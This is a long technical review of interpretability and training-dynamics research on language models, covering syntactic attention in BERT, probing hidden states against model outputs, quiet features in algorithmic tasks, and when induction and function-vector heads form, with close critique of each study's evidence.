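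They think the alternative relies more on the general content of a passage than on local grammar. Their evidence comes from the test with short fragments, in which they took fragments of different lengths from 1,000 documents, masked one token in each, and recorded the probability the model gave that token. Under the penalty, predictions improved first for the longest fragments and then for shorter and shorter ones. In ordinary BERT they improved for all lengths at once, but its checkpoints were further apart by then, which could have hidden a similar sequence.

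The penalised models also attended less to the nearest words. It's unclear whether they spread their attention widely or focused it on a few distant words. The paper's text reports higher attention entropy under the penalty, which would mean a wider spread, but the plot's caption reports lower entropy.

The shift towards distant words could also have a more mundane explanation. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, as "ugly" and "nests" are, so penalizing attention between them partly penalizes attention to nearby words. That penalty, rather than competition between two strategies, may explain why the model used distant words. The early break in the loss is better evidence for competition, since a penalty that only hindered the model would not be expected to improve its predictions, even briefly.

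### Removing the penalty partway through

If the two strategies compete, it might help to hold back syntactic attention for a while and then allow it. Chen and colleagues trained a series of models with the penalty on at the start and removed it at different steps. The results depended on whether they removed it before, during or after the alternative strategy onset:

| Penalty removed | Parse score afterwards | Quality at 100,000 steps |
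|---|---|---|
| Well before step 6,000 | Jumps earlier and higher than usual | As good as ordinary BERT, or slightly better |
| Around step 6,000 | Jumps late and weakly, if at all | Worst on loss, GLUE and BLiMP |
| Well after step 6,000 | No clear jump | Worse than ordinary BERT, but better than removal around step 6,000 |

Removing the penalty early has only a small benefit. The best model, with the penalty on for 3,000 steps, had a loss of 1.75, compared with 1.77 for ordinary BERT. The researchers chose 3,000 because it gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000, so that choice may account for some of the difference. By step 300,000 the two models had equal loss, although their predictions still differed more than those of two ordinary runs do.

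The harm from removing the penalty around step 6,000 is more striking. It appeared in every group of BLiMP tasks except ellipsis, and it remained when the researchers gave every model exactly 50,000 steps without the penalty. They attribute it to a break being a fragile point in training, when changing the objective can harm the model for a long time. The model may have begun to reorganise around distant words but be unable to rely on them yet. When the objective changes, it would stop building that strategy after already losing some of its ability to build the other. The experiments don't test this account directly.

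The learning rate might also matter. It rises until step 10,000, so the alternative strategy onset falls within warm-up, while the model's updates were still getting larger. Warm-up can't be the whole explanation, because removing the penalty at step 3,000 did no harm. Repeating the experiment with a shorter warm-up would show whether the fragile point moves with the break or with the learning rate.

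### Is the structure necessary?

By step 100,000, ordinary BERT scored 0.24 above chance (0.50) on BLiMP, and the penalised models scored 0.17 above it, about 70 percent as much. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar is therefore too strong as a description of these scores. In their closing discussion, they say more carefully that certain capabilities depend on the structure, but that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of them.

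The scores of finished models seem to be evidence against even this weaker claim. Across the 25 MultiBERTs runs, which differ only in their seeds, the parse score did not correlate significantly with BLiMP accuracy or the loss. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, take this to mean that the strength of syntactic attention doesn't causally explain how good a model's grammar eventually becomes.

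In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra replies that runs with different seeds may not differ enough to show an effect. That seems right, since the BLiMP scores of these runs all lie around 0.83 or 0.84, and with 25 runs a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The result also fits a threshold, where every run already has enough syntactic attention and a bit more doesn't help.

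For this test, the paper reports an *R*² of −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the loss, but a fitted straight line can't have a negative *R*² on the data it was fitted to. The values are about what a program would return if it treated each BLiMP score or loss as a direct prediction of the parse score, for example 0.84 as a prediction of 0.42. If so, they measure the distance between two different scales rather than correlation. The only usable evidence is the scatter plots, which show no visible trend.

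Another objection is that attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses. A head can attend strongly to a word and still pass on very little, because the amount also depends on the vector the head takes from that word. Other researchers have disguised a model's attention weights without damaging its performance. Chen and colleagues accept this as a reason for caution, but reply that they intervened on attention as well as observing it, and the model's grammatical ability changed as a result.

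They also argue that intervening during training is better than intervening on a finished model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach and finds that manipulating selected attention heads in trained models raises the probability of grammatical sentences in which a phrase has moved from its usual place, as "which book" has in "which book did she read". This is evidence that the heads affect the output, but it can't show that a model needed such heads to learn grammar. A head might be left over from early training and no longer do anything useful, yet disturbing it could still cause damage because other parts of the network have adapted to it.

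In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes image classifiers in which single neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though they look essential in the finished network.

Intervening during training has its own weakness, because the penalty may also change other things. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause could be something closely tied to syntactic attention. They reply that their penalty targets syntax specifically, and that when they shifted the structure onset to different times, the capabilities onset kept following it. The second point is stronger, because the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, which could hurt grammar by itself. A control could penalise attention between unrelated words that are equally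 close together. If BLiMP scores fell just as much, the case for syntax would be much weaker.

The study covers only one architecture, with three seeds per setting. Chen and colleagues note that abrupt breaks may partly reflect poor training settings and might vanish with better ones, as the detours did in Hu and colleagues' grokking runs.

### The same comparison in other models

The closest replication is by Aoyama and Wilcox, who were studying why models' predictions fit human reading times best early in training. They adapted the parse score to Pythia and small GPT-2 models. They located the break at the first checkpoint where the score exceeded a fixed level, which is less sensitive to fluctuations than the second-difference rule.

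In three Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, the parse score crossed the level at about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right afterwards. BERT's structure onset came after about 2.6 billion tokens, but BERT predicts only 15 percent of its tokens, so it had made roughly 390 million predictions by then. Measured in predictions, the BERT and Pythia onsets are fairly close, though that could be a coincidence. Pythia's neighbouring checkpoints are at about 256 million and 1 billion tokens, so the order of its parse-score and BLiMP breaks depends on very few measurements.

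The order is less clear in GPT-2. BLiMP accuracy was already rising after 4 million tokens, stopped rising between 32 and 64 million, when syntactic attention formed, and then rose again. These models therefore learned some grammar before syntactic attention formed. Word frequencies and short phrases may be enough to get the easier pairs right, and perhaps only the second rise depends on syntactic attention.

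Aoyama and Wilcox also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a version of the same penalty, at λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. After the point where syntactic attention normally forms, the unpenalised model scored highest on BLiMP and the strongly penalised one lowest. This agrees with the BERT result, and the effect grew with the penalty, but the objection about nearby words applies here too.

A rise in BLiMP accuracy can combine two kinds of learning. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 2,000 steps and saved them every 100. For each minimal pair, they found the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast and checked whether either version of it appeared word for word in the training text. On five BLiMP sets, accuracy reached 80 percent earlier for pairs with a phrase that had appeared there than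 for the other pairs.

Muckatira and colleagues tested whether the delay was due to chance by dividing the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, which rarely produced so large a gap. Word frequency could still explain the delay, because phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which models learn earlier anyway. The five sets were also ones where a delay was measurable and statistically significant. A sixth set, on agreement between determiners and nouns, had no delay.

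BERT's capabilities onset is measured from an average over all BLiMP pairs, so it could mark when the model learned many specific phrases or when it began to apply grammatical rules to new ones. Splitting the BLiMP curve by the model's exposure to the phrases in training would help distinguish these, and would show which one the penalty on syntactic attention holds back.

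## Information in hidden states before it reaches the output

BERT's grammar scores began to rise only after its attention patterns had changed. Part of such a delay may occur because the readout does not yet use information that the hidden states already contain. The best evidence for this comes from Pythia. Small models trained on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks also seem to build up information before their outputs improve, though some of that lead comes from how the researchers defined and measured it.

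### Splitting a change in score

Between two checkpoints, the hidden state *h* changes by Δ*h* and a token's row in the readout, *w*, changes by Δ*w*. He and colleagues split the change in the token's score into three terms:

Δ(*h* · *w*) = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The first term is the change if only the hidden state moves, and the second is the change if only the readout moves. The third appears only when both move. The same formula works for the margin between "are" and "is" if *w* is the difference between their rows.

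In an invented example with a plural subject, the hidden state goes from (1, 2) to (2, 2), and the difference between the rows goes from (0.5, −1) to (3, −1). The four possible margins are:

| | Early readout | Later readout |
|---|---|---|
| Early hidden state | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Later hidden state | −1.0 | +4.0 |

The early hidden state gives the wrong verb under the early readout and the right one under the later readout. The margin rises from −1.5 to +4.0. Of that 5.5 increase, 0.5 comes from the change in the hidden state, 2.5 from the change in the readout, and 2.5 from the interaction between the two. A researcher who has only the model's outputs can't recover this split, because the two margins fit many others equally well. Using a smooth score instead of accuracy doesn't solve this, because the margin is already a smooth score.

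The other two entries in the table require a readout swap, in which the researcher decodes one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout.

### Subject number in Pythia

He and colleagues compared a linear probe with the model's own choice between two verb forms. They also decoded the same hidden states with readouts from other checkpoints and recorded how well the best one did. This table covers the tests on which the probe started near chance:

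| Test | Model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's choice, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Model's choice, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 6.9B | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| "The judge by the street" | 6.9B | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 1B | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| "The judge by the street" | 1B | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
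| "The author that admires the senators" | 1B | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 6.9B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The "judge" prompts are better evidence than the "keys" prompts. In the "keys" set, the noun after the subject is always singular, so a probe can identify a plural subject just by detecting a plural noun in the hidden state. In the "judge" set, the two nouns differ in number in 966 of 2,000 prompts, so a probe has to distinguish the subject from the other noun. The probe still scored 0.95 or more at step 512, when the model's own answers were no better than guesses.

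On these prompts, the information is present in the hidden states before it reaches the output. The 6.9B model's choices had improved by step 1,000, Pythia's next public checkpoint after step 512, so the delay could be anywhere from a few steps to several hundred.

The probe doesn't always improve before the model's choices do, either. For "herself" and "himself", the two improved together. On two other kinds of task, the probe did well before the model had any training. It scored about 0.93 at finding the recipient in "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", and 0.86 to 0.89 on comparing two numbers, so an early gap on those tasks can't show that the model learned something it was not yet expressing.

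Probes sometimes still outperform the model's output at the end of training. On prompts like "The author that admires the senators", the probe on Pythia-6.9B was perfect, but the model chose the right verb form only 75 percent of the time. Even that figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the test compares just two tokens. Over the whole vocabulary, the correct verb was never the most probable next token for these prompts.

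If a late readout were the only obstacle, some later readout should have been able to decode the hidden states from step 512. The column for the best other readout shows that none of the intermediate ones could, though the search left out the final readout. So the second term of the formula was not enough on its own, and the hidden states also had to change until subject number lay along a direction that a readout was using.

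### Swapping one readout for another

Pythia's readout reorganises most between steps 512 and 1,600, so it did change a lot in this period. In OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found the strongest change between steps 9,000 and 28,000, a similar fraction of the run, but the evidence is weaker (*p* = 0.12).

Swapping readouts on ordinary text suggests that the early readout lags behind the hidden states. Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 had a loss 1.50 nats lower with the readout from step 1,000 than with their own, and those from step 512 had a loss 0.15 nats lower. The large average gain at step 256 comes mostly from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data. The text came from Wikipedia in nine languages, and only 2.3 percent of the tokens were English. On English alone, the step-1,000 readout raised the step-256 loss by 0.73 nats, and the best alternative readout lowered it by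 only 0.05 nats.

To test verb agreement, the researchers took Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 and replaced that step's readout with the one from the end of training. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts rose from 0.800 to 0.925, or from 256 to 296 correct answers out of 320. The 40 additional correct answers are not independent, because the prompts use only 20 nouns, each in the singular and the plural with the same eight phrases.

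When they first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, the gain disappeared and accuracy fell to 0.566, well below that of the model's own readout. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between rows, so the gain came from where the final rows point in the hidden state's coordinates, not from a better arrangement of the words relative to each other.

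It is debatable which version of the swap is right. One argument for the plain swap is that the model never applies such a rotation. Another is that the rotation is a best fit over the whole vocabulary, so it can easily turn the one direction that separates "are" from "is" away from the relevant information. But if the result depends this much on the coordinates, the final readout isn't a neutral test of what an early hidden state contains.

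A further experiment shows that only a few directions are involved. He and colleagues rebuilt the final readout from their crosscoder's features and used it to decode the step-1,000 hidden states, with an accuracy of 0.900 on half of the prompts. Removing the eight features that contributed most to the agreement margin reduced accuracy to 0.487. Keeping only those eight gave 0.938, and removing eight comparable random features gave 0.931. No small set of features had a similar effect on the task of finding the recipient, although the rebuilt readout was below chance on that task to begin with.

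### Training the readout faster

Swaps can't show what sets the timing, so He and colleagues also trained four models of 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of normal, normal, or four times normal. The fourth had a shorter warm-up.

| Readout's learning rate | Median step at which its features peaked | Gap between probe and output closed by |
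|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | Step 2,048 |
| 1× | 64 | Step 1,024 |
| 4× | 32 | Step 1,024 |

The gap in this experiment concerns which of four frequency classes the next token belongs to, not grammar. A faster readout narrowed the gap at steps 256 and 512. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the gap also closed earlier at 4× than at 1×, so the evidence for earlier closing comes from the slow run.

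Halving the learning-rate warm-up did not change the peak of the features. Without this result, the warm-up might have explained the timing, because Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, inside the window in which its readout reorganises.

At step 128, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats lower than the normal run's, but all the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. An early comparison of training methods could therefore favour the one with the faster readout even if its advantage doesn't last.

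This experiment is an intervention, but a small one, with a single run per setting. The readout holds about 42 percent of the parameters in these models but about 10 percent in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Changing the readout's learning rate also changed the hidden states, because the whole model trains together.

A behavioural onset dated from a model's outputs marks when the hidden state and the readout first fit together well enough. In roughly the first percent of a run like Pythia's, this can happen later than the step at which a linear probe finds the information, and a setting that hardly affects the finished model can change the date. Many published onsets fall in or near this period, including the formation of induction heads. The problem is less of a concern later in training. From about step 1,000, nearly every hidden state in the swap experiments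 did best with its own readout or the next checkpoint's, so a lagging readout is unlikely to explain a skill that appears at step 50,000. For early skills, He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own accuracy alongside a probe's score, including its score at step 0, and results from a set of swapped readouts.

### Quiet features on a flat loss

In Pythia, the information was missing from the output for a few hundred steps. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for longer delays in small transformers trained on ten algorithmic tasks. These include binary addition and multiplication, finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum (maximum subarray), and several graph problems, such as breadth-first search. They trained 18,544 models, each only on fresh examples, so the models could not first memorise a training set,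 as happens in grokking.

On six of the ten tasks, the best loss achieved at each compute budget stayed flat or fell slowly as the budget grew, then dropped steeply. Loss curves within single runs had similar shapes.

The researchers then trained linear probes for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would compute. They call a feature quiet if the probe detects it before the loss drops, and loud if it appears during or after the drop. The carry was a quiet feature when adding numbers, and so was the queue in breadth-first search, which is the list of nodes the algorithm has found but not yet explored.

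Binary addition shows why a useful feature might leave the loss unchanged. Each output digit depends on three bits: a digit from each number and the carry from the previous column. The output is 1 if an odd number of these bits are 1. If a model has the carry and one digit but not the other, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the missing digit is. The loss is then 0.69 nats, the same as if the model had none of the three bits. The carry reduces the loss only once the model also has both digits. Naidu and colleagues suggest this all-or-nothing dependence as one reason for the plateau. It also fits their plots, in which the next digit of the first number is a loud feature.

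To test whether the models use these features, they removed them from the hidden states. For a probe with weights *w* and constant *b*, they replaced the hidden state *x* with

*x*\* = *x* − ((*w* · *x* + *b*) / |*w*|²) *w*

This is the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided. With *w* = (2, 0) and *b* = 0, for example, the hidden state (3, 5) becomes (0, 5). The table shows how much more accuracy fell than when they removed a random direction:

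| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 / 32 / 64 bits | Carry | −41.2 / −50.4 / −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 / 32 / 64 bits | Next digit of the first number | 0.0 / −92.7 / −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next digit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 nodes | Queue | −43.6 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

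The results for the carry and the queue are strong evidence that the models depend on those directions. The next-digit results show a limit of the method. No model can add two numbers without knowing their digits, so if the edit caused a change of 0.0 in a 16-bit model, the model must have had the digit in some other direction, layer or position that the edit didn't touch. The general objection is in the title of *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026). A useful check is to train a new probe on the edited hidden states. If it still finds the feature, the edit didn't remove it.

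The ablations also don't test models on the plateau. In an earlier version of the paper, the unedited addition models have losses of around one billionth, so they had already learned to add. The experiment shows that a model uses the carry once it can add, but not whether the early form of the carry, on the plateau, later became part of the working algorithm. There is some reason to doubt that it did. For many quiet features, the probe's loss fell before the transition and rose again after it, though it stayed lower than for a network with random weights, so the models may have replaced the early representation with another.

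The plateau may also be less flat than it looks. On the addition, multiplication and maximum subarray tasks, the models learned the features for early positions in the sequence first. A 16-bit sum has 17 output digits, so mastering two of them would lower a model's average loss by about 12 percent, which is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot. Comparing each position's probe with the loss at that position would show how much of the delay remains.

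### Effective rank and late skills

Billa studied models of six sizes on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, comparing several internal measurements with when the models learned each task. The effective rank of the hidden states collapsed before the models learned hard tasks, but at about the same time as they learned easy ones.

The lead on hard tasks is much less informative than it sounds, because the collapse always comes within the first 1,000 steps, while the dates of acquisition vary enormously. These are the steps at which three of the models acquired four tasks at the highest level of difficulty:

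| Task | 405,000 parameters | 7.4 million | 85 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| Sorting | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 8,100 | 6,000 |
| Multiplication | Never | 56,000 | 43,000 |

For multiplication, the lowest effective rank is guaranteed to come before acquisition because Billa searched for it only in the first 10,000 steps. Always picking step 300, without looking at the model, would do just as well, since step 300 comes before acquisition in all 52 cases in Billa's full table where a model acquired a hard task.

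In the original version of the study, Billa found that the collapse mostly didn't help predict which skill comes next, which limits its usefulness as a precursor. The order of some pairs of tasks changed with model size, with addition coming before modular arithmetic in one model and after it in another. Early effective rank predicted the direction of the change only 26 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Freezing a layer of the smallest model during the first 1,000 steps also gave no clear evidence about causes. With one seed, freezing the output layer delayed addition by 14,000 steps and freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000, but with another seed both delayed it.

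The comparison with other internal measurements has the same weakness. For the smallest model, the original version reports how often each one changed before the behaviour did:

| Measurement | Share of cases in which it came first |
|---|---|
| Effective rank of the hidden states | 86% |
| Effective rank of the gradients | About 62% |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | About 50% |
| Sharpest curvature of the loss | 17% |
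| Local learning coefficient | 0% |

A measurement ranks higher here if it has an early event, even if that event is unrelated to the task. The zero for the local learning coefficient (LLC) also needs care, because the original version and the revision describe the LLC differently. The original counts it as changing at the same time as behaviour in 23 of 24 cases, while the revision finds no event in its curve that can be dated. The LLC doesn't lead in either version. Billa contrasts this with earlier work, but Hoogland and colleagues reported that most LLC stages coincide with changes in structure or behaviour, not that the LLC changes first.

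The April 2026 revision also changed which tasks count as hard. The original version counted addition, modular arithmetic, multiplication and sorting. The collapse came first in 100 percent of these tasks in the two smallest models but only 75 percent in the next two, which is what three tasks out of four would give. The revision leaves sorting out and reports 100 percent at every model size for the middle level of difficulty. The new grouping is reasonable because models learn sorting quickly, but it also removes the most likely exception. Across all levels of difficulty, the revision reports 89 percent for the models with 25 and 85 million parameters.

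The conclusion about Pythia changed more in the revision. Billa originally found that a task's effective rank lagged behind behaviour in Pythia-160M, with mixed results in Pythia-410M, and concluded that the lead doesn't carry over to ordinary pretraining. In Pythia-2.8B, the effective rank showed no unusual change around step 65,000, where the model's arithmetic changes abruptly. In the revision, Billa adds a logical deduction task that is hard for Pythia-2.8B, reports a lead of about 49,000 steps, and concludes that the pattern can persist in larger models.

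That lead is based on only 26 test items, so the standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent is about 10 percentage points, and it is uncertain when the model acquired the task. The effective rank also collapses in the first few hundred steps of a Pythia run, so a lead of 49,000 steps means little more than that the model acquired the task around step 49,000. The original, negative conclusion seems better supported.

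### Is the probe doing the work?

The claim that information appears in hidden states before it reaches the output relies heavily on probes, which may learn the task themselves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured this by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control, so a probe that scores 0.95 on the real labels and 0.90 on the random ones has a selectivity of only 0.05. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

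Comparing a probe's accuracy across training steps helps distinguish information in the hidden states from what the probe learned itself, which a single measurement can't do. If the probe had learned the task by itself, it should do equally well at step 0 and step 512, but on the "judge" prompts its accuracy rose from about chance to 0.95 or more.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes' scores on random control labels changed very little over training compared with their scores on real tasks. This is evidence against the objection that training helps any probe to memorise by making words easier to tell apart. On two tasks, which concern a word's place in the parse of its sentence, the control labels were easier to decode than the real ones, so selectivity was negative, but it still rose steadily. The change in selectivity therefore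 seems more useful for dating than its level.

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that control tasks are unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews this debate and summarises a more basic problem with probes. A sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input, so accuracy means little without a baseline. Subject number is in the prompt from the start, and training changes how easily a simple classifier can extract it from one hidden state.

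Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), directly measure how easily a probe can extract labels from hidden states. They count the bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise many words needs a long message, even if it ends up accurate. Plotting message length across checkpoints would probably date the appearance of the information better than plotting accuracy.

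The split by noun, the shuffled labels and the probe at step 0 together answer the objection fairly well for verb agreement in Pythia. Billa's probes are less convincing on tasks with only two or three possible answers, such as parity.

The carry in binary addition is a harder case. The first *i* columns of a sum produce a carry exactly when

(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub>) + 2(*x*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>) + … + 2<sup>*i*−1</sup>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≥ 2<sup>*i*</sup>

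The left side is a weighted sum of the digits, and a linear probe compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so the probe itself could compute the carry from a hidden state that contained only the digits. Naidu and colleagues used a baseline with random weights, which rules out the explanation that the probe is just reading digits passed through an untrained network. But the trained network may have learned to gather the digits in one place and not yet to add them. Removing the digits' directions from the hidden state before training the probe would better test whether the model had computed a carry during the plateau.

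## Attention patterns: why breaks are sudden and when they come

Researchers know more about the induction head than about any other attention head that brings information from earlier in a text to the next prediction. It forms early in the training of nearly every language model with at least two layers.

### How an induction head works

An induction head continues repeated text. Suppose a model reads three random words twice, "cup nine blue cup nine blue", and has just reached the second "cup". The first time, "nine" followed "cup", so "nine" is a good guess. It takes two heads in different layers to produce it:

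1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at the first "nine" now contains the information that "cup" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, attends from the second "cup" to the position whose vector says that "cup" came before. That position is "nine", and the head raises the score of "nine" as the next token.

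This works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never appeared together in the training text. One layer normally isn't enough, because the vectors at "nine" and at the second "cup" have nothing in common until the previous-token head has run.

The prefix-matching score measures how well a head attends to the right place. Researchers give the model a random sequence of *n* tokens twice. Over the second copy, they average the attention from each token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence:

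score = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*=*n*+1…2*n*</sub> α(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1)

Here α(*i*, *j*) is the head's attention from position *i* to position *j*. In the example, *n* is 3, so the second "cup", at position 4, should attend to position 2. If the attention from the last three words to the right positions is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. With the usual 50 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Crosbie and Shutova report in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) that about 3 percent of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98.

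A head can attend to the right token without raising that token's score, so Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head only if it does both.

### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is any improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text in its context, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens, which rose in the same window of training as the prefix-matching scores. They inferred that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in models of any size. The shared timing is weak evidence by itself, especially for the large models, which had only about 15 checkpoints each.

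They also ran two experiments that test the link more directly. In the first, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a key, a vector that it computes at each earlier position. The modified heads could blend the keys of neighbouring positions:

new key at *j* = *s* · key<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − *s*) · key<sub>*j*−1</sub>

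The model learns *s*, a value between 0 and 1, during training. The key at "nine" can now include information about "cup" without help from another head. With this change, one-layer models, which normally gain little from extra context, gained much more, and deeper models improved earlier than usual.

In the second experiment, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models that consist only of attention layers, almost all of the gain from context came from the induction heads. They had no such results for their largest models, and suggested that the window in those models might instead be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads and other mechanisms would then appear together without one causing the other.

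### Function-vector heads

Most researchers now use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to complete a new one. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to continue with "Cairo". Literal copying can't produce this answer because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer made sense. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

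Yin and Steinhardt disabled the highest-scoring induction heads and, separately, the highest-scoring function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy fell more without the function-vector heads, and the difference grew with model size. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy somewhat, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so this had disabled some function-vector heads too. When they left the top 2 percent of function-vector heads active, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

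For the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens, however, induction heads mattered more in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues may therefore be right about their own measure, but we can infer little about few-shot learning from it.

In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose at around step 1,000, but function-vector scores rose only from around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction scores. If function-vector heads drive few-shot learning in the finished model, either something else drove the early improvement, or these heads were already useful while their scores were still low. Disabling heads in a finished model can't show which explanation is right. The dates are also rough, because each model had only eight checkpoints.

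Many strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone to function-vector heads. But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so not every function-vector head has to start as an induction head.

### Training with copying suppressed

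Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea directly by discouraging copying during training and checking whether few-shot learning still developed. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, using Pythia's settings. They trained one normally. For the other, the loss left out every token that completed a pair already present in the context. If "cup nine" has occurred once, for example, the loss doesn't count the prediction of "nine" after a later "cup". This rule excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

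HAPAX greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed random repeated sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3 percent. A third model, whose loss ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random, scored 93.5 percent, so the smaller number of tokens in the loss doesn't explain the drop. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and their scores rose sharply early in training. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

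The HAPAX model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks that call for answers from outside the prompt, it averaged 19.5 percent, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6 percent. In some of these tasks, the right answer can still appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. That lead probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because every answer in such a prompt is wrong for the question, which penalises a model that tends to copy. A more informative result is that both models began to improve on this version of the test at about the same point in training.

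The sudden formation of induction heads is therefore not a precondition for this kind of few-shot learning, at least in models of this size. Like the penalty on syntactic attention in BERT, this intervention happened during training, so it is stronger evidence than disabling heads in a finished model. However, HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it, and one induction head might be enough. Both models also did poorly on some tasks, scoring 4.3 and 6.1 percent on word translation. The main comparison used one seed, although two further seeds and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

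The study also shows that the jump Olsson and colleagues saw comes mostly from the model learning to copy. When Şahin and colleagues computed the gain from context only at positions where copying can't help, the ordinary model no longer had a sudden rise.

### A formula for when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict most of the variation in when induction heads form. They dated the onset in 35 models by fitting joined straight lines to the best head's prefix-matching score, and arrived at

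onset in updates = *e*<sup>13.26</sup> / (batch<sup>0.37</sup> × context<sup>0.62</sup>)

Batch is the number of sequences in each update, and context is the number of tokens in each sequence. The numerator is about 574,000. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5 = 205, so the heads should form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The table compares the formula's predictions with Aoyama and colleagues' three-seed averages, where they report them. The last row uses Pythia's settings.

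| Batch | Context | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million | 810 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million | – |

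Doubling the batch reduces the number of updates by 23 percent but increases the number of tokens by 55 percent.

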